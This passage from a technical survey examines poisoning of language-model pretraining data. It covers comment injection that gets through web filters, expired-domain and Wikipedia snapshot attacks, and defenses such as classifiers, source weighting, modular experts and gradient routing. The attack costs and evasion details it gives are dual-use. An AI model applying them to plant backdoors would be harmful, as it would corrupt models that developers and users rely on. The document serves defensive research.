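The calculations so far start with 250 poisoned documents already in the training data. Developers filter out most of what a web crawler collects, so an attacker has to post more than 250 documents to get that many in. This filtering therefore affects how much poison a training-time defense has to handle.

### From web page to training document

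Olmo 3's developers have published their filtering pipeline in detail. They started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and processed them in four steps:

1. They extracted the readable text from each page's code and dropped menus and other clutter.
2. They applied simple rules that remove pages from blocklisted sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A small classifier then removed pages that weren't in English. This step eliminated 84.6% of the documents.
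3. They removed exact copies, near-copies, and repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. About 9.7 billion documents remained, or 3.8% of the original number (calculated).
4. A quality classifier scored each document by how much it resembled chatbot conversations and clear explanations rather than random web text. The developers dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones.

None of these steps is designed to remove poison, and safety filtering usually isn't either. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content as the targets of its filtering, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

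### How much injected text gets through?

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much text posted in public comments would end up in training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and looked for comment sections. For pages with comments, they edited saved copies, not the live sites, replacing existing comments with question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the edited copies through Olmo 3's text extractor and filters.

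| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extractor keeps the injected text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the injected comments were on pages that differed from one another. If 0.13% of attempts succeed overall, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data.

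Whether a page passes the filters seems to depend much more on the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with injected comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Rewording the injected text over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, didn't significantly raise its survival rate either. Filtering therefore removes clean text at almost the same rate as poison, so the poison's share of the data hardly changes. Filtering still helps against simple backdoors because they depend on the number of poisoned documents, which it reduces.

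### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 190,000 attempts is for an attacker who tries pages at random, although 96.6% of them have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts (calculated). But HALFLIFE treats every comment section as open to the attacker. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments allowed posting without an account. The estimate also doesn't account for spam filters or moderators deleting a comment before a crawler visits the page.

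The estimate also combines results for two different kinds of poison. The threshold of 250 documents comes from the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments in HALFLIFE were fluent and had only about 50 tokens each, so 250 of them would contain 3% as much text. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and 6 million attempts (calculated). Long passages of random characters might also fail filters that fluent comments pass.

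Results could differ for other pipelines. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same filters on text from three extraction programs. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. Combining the surviving pages from all three gave up to 71% more text, but a poisoned page would then get into the training data if it survived with any one of them.

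Extraction is also where a developer could most easily block comments. Trafilatura, one of the three programs, keeps comments by default but has a setting to drop them. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. Removing them would discard useful discussions, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who publishes whole pages.

Quality filters may also become looser as developers use more computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that a run of 10²³ operations, about five times the 13-billion-parameter run, would get the best benchmark results by keeping the top 10% of one web collection or the top 30% of another. Both shares increase with computation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that unfiltered Common Crawl text would beat every filter it tested given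 enough computation, though this could take up to about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a million times what Olmo 3 took (calculated), so developers probably won't stop using quality filters soon.

Advertisements turned out not to be a useful route for attackers. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and this crawler doesn't run them. About 6% did contain text, but the examples the researchers checked by hand were all automatic filler or stray code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the ads appeared in separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's text.

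### Deduplication and rewriting

Deduplication works against an attacker who posts the same text many times, but it does little against varied text, which language models can easily produce. Hu and colleagues, for instance, gave their poisoned documents thousands of different topics and dozens of styles. Removing repeated passages, which HALFLIFE didn't test, could catch a sentence shared by many otherwise different pages. But Olmo 3's 500-byte minimum for removal is about twice the length of the average injected comment. A lower minimum would catch more, but it would also delete common quotations and standard phrases.

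Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | Part checked | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
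| Prompt repeated after a trigger | Repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is more selective than the filters, because it removes strange strings and keeps most of the meaning. A backdoor requires both its trigger and its behavior, so removing the trigger from 93% of documents should protect a model well even when the harmful content survives. But a trigger made of ordinary words would probably survive about as often as other content. If an attacker states the link between trigger and behavior as a fact, as in the agent experiments, paraphrasing would probably preserve many of these statements. Nobody appears to have tested this.

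Rewriting also takes far more computation than filtering. Using a 1-billion-parameter model to read and rewrite all 260 billion tokens would add about 5% to the computation for the 13-billion-parameter run (calculated). That model might preserve triggers more or less often than GPT-4o-mini did. The developer would also have to train only on the rewritten text, because mixing in the original pages, for example to preserve code and exact names, would reintroduce any poison in them.

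### Filters for a known topic

Developers can build much more precise filters when they know what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone make biological weapons. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers. Any document with at least two of these terms could then go to a small classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents.

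On test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision (the share of flagged documents that belonged to the topic) of 44% to 58%. It flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with and without filtering. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about the topic from 43% to about 35%, where guessing gives 25%, and barely changed general ability. The version of the filter that used the most computation added 0.83% to the training computation. More than half of that was used by a large model to write and label training examples, and scanning the data took about 0.25% (calculated).

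In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar filter they built at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A large model given written instructions scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

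These scores came from test documents written by language models, and they didn't predict performance on real data. When the researchers used the large model to recheck what the small one had flagged, the combined filter no longer reduced harmful knowledge. Filtering with the small model alone lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would again score 25%.

A filter can also remove part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine by excluding individual medical tokens from training. Their token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, and their document classifier scored 0.941, but removing tokens did less damage to related subjects for the same loss of medical ability. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability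 to what an ordinary model reaches with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. If a classifier could recognize a poisoned comment, the same method could remove the comment and keep the rest of the page.

### Filters for an unknown trigger

In all three projects, the researchers started with examples of what they wanted to remove, or could easily produce some. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the behavior has nothing to label. Chen, Tucker and colleagues also tried a filter based on loss, which flags a document if a model specialized in harmful material predicts it much better than an ordinary model does. That comparison could in principle expose a backdoor, but the defender would first need poisoned documents to train the specialized model.

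Missed documents also matter more when filtering out backdoors than when filtering out a topic. A model needs many documents to learn a technical subject, so a topic filter that misses 2% of them can still work, but a few hundred missed documents can plant a simple backdoor. Unlike people who write biology papers, an attacker is also trying to get past the filter.

Poison written as ordinary prose, as in the agent experiments, has few features that a filter can detect. A defender could flag every document that mentions a dangerous type of command, but this would also flag legitimate installation guides and security advice. A strong language model could check whether each document's claims are true and might catch some planted statements, but the web also contains many honest mistakes and claims that nobody can check.

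Poison doesn't have to contain anything false or harmful. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal private training data. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most versions of these filters caught none of the poison, which looked like normal training examples. The fine-tuning data was about 2% poison, whereas a web crawl would contain a far smaller share of poison and more unusual clean text.

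### When almost everything is clean

Even a good detector mostly flags clean documents when poison is very rare. Suppose a corpus has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 225 poisoned documents and wrongly flags about 260,000 clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 1,160 is poisoned. (This example is calculated, and no published detector is known to perform this well on unknown triggers.)

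Real classifiers show the same pattern with less extreme numbers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a safety classifier on text from Olmo 3's data. Of 975 documents the classifier had rated severely harmful, reviewers confirmed 2.7% and found 61% harmless. Typical false alarms included domain registration records, safety data sheets for chemicals, and source code. The audit didn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

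A developer who only wants to remove poison can tolerate these false alarms, because discarding 260,000 documents removes only 0.1% of the corpus. The damage depends on which documents the detector flags, since losing most safety data sheets would do more harm than losing the same amount of text at random.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know whether an attack took place. Reading 260,000 documents at one per minute would take a person more than two years of full-time work. A language model could read them much faster. At 1,000 tokens per document, even a model with 1.3 trillion parameters would use about 3% as much computation as the 13-billion-parameter run (calculated). But the model would have to recognize the poison, and the 25 poisoned documents that the detector missed would not be among those it checked.

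## Could documents be weighted by where they came from?

Most data filters are based on a document's text, but developers often also know which site it came from, who can publish there and when a crawler collected it. They already repeat some sources and drop others to improve quality. They could also favor sources where strangers would struggle to plant text.

There is no standard method for weighting pretraining documents by source, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether doing so protects against poisoned data. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) comes closest, but it studies the stored memories that an AI agent looks up while it works, not training data. The experiment adds 360 poisoned memories, about 1.2% of the collection, and varies how much a trust label affects each memory's ranking. In the basic setup, all of the poisoned memories and none of the genuine conversations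 are labeled "untrusted". Web text has no such labels, so a pretraining team would have to estimate trust from indirect evidence.

### A possible design

Suppose a developer gives each source s a trust weight w_s between 0 and 1 by multiplying three scores. (This design is an illustration, and its figures are calculated.)

- **Who can write there.** A journal whose editors check every article scores high, and a site where anyone can post without an account scores low.
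- **Age.** A domain that has had the same owner for ten years scores higher than one registered last month.
- **Edit history.** A passage that has survived several crawls or many later edits scores higher than one that appeared the day before the crawl.

The weight can determine how often the model trains on a document. If the run uses T tokens and document i contains |x_i| tokens, the expected number of passes over that document is

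$$r_i=\frac{T\,w_{s(i)}}{\sum_j w_{s(j)}\,|x_j|}$$

where the sum covers every document in the pool. If T equals that sum, each document's expected number of passes is simply its weight. With a weight of 0.1, one in ten documents from a low-trust source gets in, so an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data has to get about 2,500 into the pool. A detector with 90% recall would have the same effect. Attackers can rewrite a document to get past a detector, but rewriting doesn't change where they posted it. The drawback is that the developer also loses 90% of the clean text from low-trust sources.

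The requirement rises tenfold only if the developer accepts a shorter run. If 90% of the pool has a weight of 0.1 and the rest has a weight of 1, the weighted pool is only 19% as large as the original. To train on as many tokens as the original pool contains, the developer has to sample every document, including the low-trust ones, about five times as often as its weight alone would imply. The next table shows the result for three pools, assuming that a repeated exposure has as much effect as a new document.

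| Low-trust share of the pool | Passes over trusted text | Passes over low-trust text | Poison needed in low-trust sources | Poison needed in trusted sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1,375 documents | 138 documents |
| 90% | 5.3 | 0.53 | 475 documents | 48 documents |
| 99% | 9.2 | 0.92 | 273 documents | 28 documents |

If nearly all the text is low-trust, the weights barely protect against an attacker who posts there. They also make an attack through a trusted source easier, because the model trains on that source many times. A developer with far more text than the run needs can avoid most of this problem.

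### Weighting the loss

The developer could instead train on every document and multiply its loss by the weight of its source. For a batch of B documents, the training objective becomes

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_{s(i)}\,\ell(x_i;\theta)$$

This keeps all the text in the run, but the developer pays the full computing cost of documents that count for little.

With plain gradient descent, a weight of 0.1 means that a document moves the parameters a tenth as far. Most language model developers use Adam or a similar optimizer, which changes each parameter by

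$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. If all the gradients of a parameter shrink tenfold, both m and √v shrink tenfold and the step stays almost the same. The weight then does nothing for parameters that only low-trust documents change, which may include some that represent a rare trigger. Where trusted text also changes a parameter, its gradients keep v large, and the weight works as intended.

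A backdoor probably involves both kinds of parameter, so only an experiment could show how much a loss weight of 0.1 would raise the requirement of 250 documents. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, lowering the learning rate 16-fold raised the number of poisoned examples needed only 4.5-fold. If loss weights followed the same pattern, a weight of 0.1 would raise the requirement from 250 to about 870 documents (calculated). This is weak evidence, because a lower learning rate also slows learning from clean examples.

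### Caps and ordering

A developer could also limit how many documents any one source contributes. With a cap of m documents per source, an attacker who needs 250 documents has to control at least 250/m sources, or 25 if the cap is ten.

That may not cost much. If a source is a web domain, and we assume a domain costs $10 a year, 25 domains would cost $250. A cap does more against backdoors that need more poison. With a cap of ten documents per domain, the 500,000 documents in the strongest agent attack by Hu and colleagues would require 50,000 domains. Those would cost about $500,000 and be much harder to register without anyone noticing.

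Defining a source is difficult. A blogging platform may host millions of unrelated authors under one domain, so a cap of ten documents per domain would discard nearly everything on it. If the developer counts each account as a source, the attacker can open more accounts. Wikipedia and other large reference sites would need an exemption, so the cap would not protect against poison placed there.

The order of the data matters too. If an attacker's 250 documents are scattered at random, about 25 of them fall in the last tenth of the run. A developer who reserves that tenth for trusted text moves those 25 earlier and ends the run with clean training. This requires no extra computation, but backdoors fade so slowly under clean training that the final tenth probably wouldn't remove one. It also puts any poison in a trusted source at the end of the run, where it helps the attacker most.

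### Strangers' text on trusted pages

Assigning one weight to a whole website gives readers' comments the same trust as the articles above them. Graf and colleagues estimate that attackers could use comments to poison 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl. They point out that this is a larger share than Wikipedia's, which is 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Protecting a few well-known sites therefore leaves a larger share of documents open to poisoning elsewhere.

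To close this gap, a developer would have to record where each passage came from. This information is often available, because comment systems leave recognizable code in a web page, which Graf and colleagues used to find comment sections. Text extraction discards that code, so the extractor would have to mark the comments first, and the training software would have to keep the marks until it calculates the loss. Loss weights can differ from token to token, so the model could train fully on an article and only lightly on the comments below it. With sampling, the developer would have to cut the comments out or treat the page as a unit.

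Comments are easy to tell apart from a site's own writing. A guest article, a reprinted press release or a page that an intruder has altered may look exactly like the site's own writing, in both the page's code and its text.

### When a trusted name changes hands

Even a site's own text is only as reliable as whoever controls the site when it is crawled. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways that trusting a site by its name can fail.

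One attack uses expired domains. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so every user has to download the images. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Controlling 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M would have cost at most $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired by the day it was released. That day, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total.

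Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and returned an error message for every image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether such poisoning would work, they replaced 1,000 images per target (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified six of the ten target images as intended.

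Language model developers usually work from text that a crawler has already saved, so a later owner of a website's domain can't change it. But the next crawl will collect the new owner's text. If the developer's trust list contains only domain names, that text will get the same weight as the previous owner's text.

The other weakness is that training datasets use periodic copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but an edit made shortly before a copy stays in that copy permanently, even if it is reverted an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way if nothing else had stopped them. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were more exposed than English, with rates of up to 25.3%. They don't expect such high rates in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people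 can edit and blocks abusers.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues propose a remedy for each attack. A dataset's publisher can guard against changed downloads by supplying a cryptographic hash of every file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code, so the user's software recalculates the hash after downloading and discards files that don't match. Publishers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers warned them.

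Checking files against their original hashes rejects any change, so it discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress their images, which changes the hash. A more tolerant type of hash would accept such changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool it. More importantly for pretraining, a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash, so it doesn't protect against poison that was already on a page when the crawler first visited.

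Wikipedia could defend against malicious edits timed to its snapshots by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism lasts about 2.5 hours on average before someone catches it, so the researchers estimate this would protect 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back and apply corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

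A developer could extend waiting to the rest of the web by training only on passages that appear in two crawls several months apart. This would make the model less up to date, and it would help only if somebody notices the poison and removes it between the crawls. Moderators are good at spotting vandalism, but a plausible false statement on a page with few readers can stay there for years.

Changes of ownership are easier to check. To find out whether anyone had already carried out the expired-domain attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. About 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed in less than a year, so a change of content alone is too common to serve as a warning. They found no domain in that dataset that showed the full pattern of an attack. One domain in another dataset did, but it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.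 A developer could use the combination of changed content and changed ownership to decide when a domain should lose its accumulated trust.

Carlini and colleagues are pessimistic about doing this for the web as a whole, writing that "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best". They mention the option of accepting information only if many websites agree on it, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. This would also remove anything that only one site reports, so it conflicts with learning rare knowledge, as limits on each document's influence do.

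### What restricting sources costs

Selecting sources carefully doesn't have to ruin a model. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the Common Pile, the openly licensed collection, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of computation. But an open license is weak evidence of security, because openly licensed text includes wikis and public code, which strangers can write or edit.

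*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what different sources contribute. The experiments started with a model trained on a trillion tokens of general web text, without news and creative writing, and added seven specialized collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts.

| Test | General web text only | With the seven collections |
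|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 54.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Average of all 31 tasks | 42.4 | 52.4 |

Part of the gain comes from the larger model's extra parameters and training. Still, programming ability depends heavily on code, which anyone can publish. A strict rule about who can write to a source would cut public code repositories and Reddit well before it cut academic papers.

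Benchmarks may miss other losses. New sites, small communities' forums and posts in dialect rarely have professional editors or long edit histories, so they would get low weights whether or not anyone had attacked them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that filters for offensive language have similarly removed valuable text from marginalized groups.

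Weighting by security creates the same difficulty for smaller languages. Their Wikipedias are often more exposed to timed edits than the English one, so they would get lower weights. But Carlini and colleagues note that multilingual datasets rely on Wikipedia more than English datasets do, so a developer who lowered those weights would lose text that is hard to replace.

### Putting the source in the text

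Discarding text loses training data, so a developer might prefer to keep it and label it with its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* by putting the website's name in front of each document. The model can use the name to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the name. The names appear for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses documents without names, because a model trained only on labeled documents performs worse without labels.

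The method worked for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though the researchers trained each only once. With 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, the labeled model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

After training, adding a website's name to a prompt can change what the model does. On commonsense questions, the name of a trivia site raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the name of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. Wikipedia's name made toxic output less likely. A model can therefore tie some of what it learns from a source to that source's label. If it did the same with a backdoor, the backdoor might work only when the prompt names a site where the attacker had posted.

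Gao and colleagues measured ability and toxicity, not backdoors, and there is reason to doubt that labels would confine a backdoor. Suppose all the poison carries a shared label for low-trust sites. Millions of clean documents carry the same label without the attacker's behavior, so the trigger predicts that behavior better than the label does. The clean number lists had the same effect in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. Separate labels for every domain wouldn't help much if the attacker spreads the poison over many domains, because the poisoned documents would share the trigger but not a label.

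### Can a model learn which sources are reliable?

A label could also affect how much the model learns from a document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the names with random aliases and added statements claiming who each alias referred to. Each statement began with one of two random tags, one for statements that agreed with the answers in the training data and the other for statements that contradicted them.

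They then fine-tuned the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. Only the tag showed which statements in this second stage were reliable. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if the statements about them carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

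Several details are discouraging for a defender:

- The model didn't treat unfamiliar sources with caution. When the researchers used a tag that the model had never seen, it learned those statements better than the ones with the unreliable tag. An attacker's new website might get the same benefit of the doubt.
- When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a statement fit the other evidence. An attacker who gets into a source with a good record could therefore have more influence than before.
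- The effect weakened as the batches grew, and pretraining uses very large batches. (The model also learned less overall with large batches, so the cause isn't clear.)

Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and they used only artificial data. They warn that a model might learn to treat widespread, consistent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, as reliable in the same way. A backdoor is even less likely than an ordinary falsehood to expose its source as unreliable, because hardly any other text could contradict it. An attacker could publish accurate articles on a site for a year, then add the poison without damaging the site's record.

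### A removable module for each source

A developer could also store what the model learns from each source in a separate part of the network, so that they can remove it later. FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues built from eight collections, works this way. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

The developers first train an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on the general web text. To add a collection, they place a copy of the model's feedforward blocks, which hold a large share of its parameters, beside the originals. They freeze everything else and train only this copy, the new expert, and its entry in the router for 50 billion tokens. Because each expert trains beside the same frozen model, the experts work together without having been trained together. The finished model has 37 billion parameters and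 uses 20 billion of them for each token.

Deleting an expert removes all influence of its collection without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. In a smaller version with four collections, the modular design scored 47.8 on average. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

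This method was designed for data owners who might want to withdraw their text, and the paper reports no test against backdoors. A defender would benefit mainly after someone discovers a trigger. With eight experts, the developer could run eight quick tests, switching off one expert each time to see when the triggered behavior disappears, and then remove that expert instead of retraining the model.

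The design protects less against poison from a general web crawl. That text trained the frozen model that everything else depends on, so nobody can remove its influence. A developer could train the central model on trusted text and put the web crawl in an expert, but deleting that expert would remove most of what the model knows. Splitting the crawl among many experts would reduce how much knowledge each deletion removes. However, each expert needs enough text to learn from, and an attacker who posts on many sites might reach several of them. The backdoor also keeps working until the developer removes the right expert.

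### Routing suspicious text into removable parameters

FlexOlmo's separation depends on the developer putting every document in the right collection. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, can tolerate sorting mistakes. The developer reserves a small part of the network and labels some of the text that the reserved part should absorb. When the model trains on the labeled text, the software blocks gradient updates to the other parameters. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part.

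Surprisingly, what the network learned from unlabeled text on the same subject also ended up in the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Their explanation is that once the reserved part has learned a subject, it helps predict all text on that subject. The remaining error is then small, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

The gradient routing paper tested whether the method could remove what a 28-million-parameter model had learned from children's stories about forests. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering out the labeled stories did, although it made the model worse on other stories. A method with a separate expert for each type of text, which is closer to FlexOlmo, worked only when every forest story had a label. The paper also reports an experiment with a 700-million-parameter model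 that routed only 20 words related to virology. After the part of the model reserved for them was deleted and the model was briefly retrained, its loss was 0.182 higher than before on virology texts and 0.032 higher on general text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured how much still leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model for one epoch on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabeled text had leaked. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more.

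If 0.7% also applied to poison, 250 missed documents would affect the remaining network about as much as two documents normally do (calculated). But in this test, the reserved part could learn Spanish from about 576 million labeled tokens. A defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't label any examples of it, so the reserved part couldn't first learn the backdoor from labeled data. Neither team tested backdoors.

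A defender could label documents by source instead. All low-trust text would then change only the reserved part, and deleting that part should remove any backdoor that text introduced, whatever its trigger. The defender would not need to find the poison. The table of token representations at the model's input may be a gap. Shilov and colleagues let all the text change it in the Spanish test, and a rare trigger could leave a trace there.

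The larger problem is again how much knowledge would be lost along with the poison. In the Spanish test, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. The most realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The subject to be removed, biology, made up 3.7% of the text, and general learning slowed by about 5% to 6%. Low-trust text could make up most of a web crawl, so the reserved part would have to be far larger, and deleting it would remove much of what the model had learned.

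A developer can use both the complete model and the reduced one. Shilov and colleagues point out that a single training run produces both, and they suggest giving the complete model only to trusted users. To defend against backdoors, a developer could divide the models by task. The complete model could answer questions, where a hidden behavior might do limited harm, and the reduced one could run commands on people's computers. That would work only if the reduced model were still capable enough to act as an agent, which nobody has tested.
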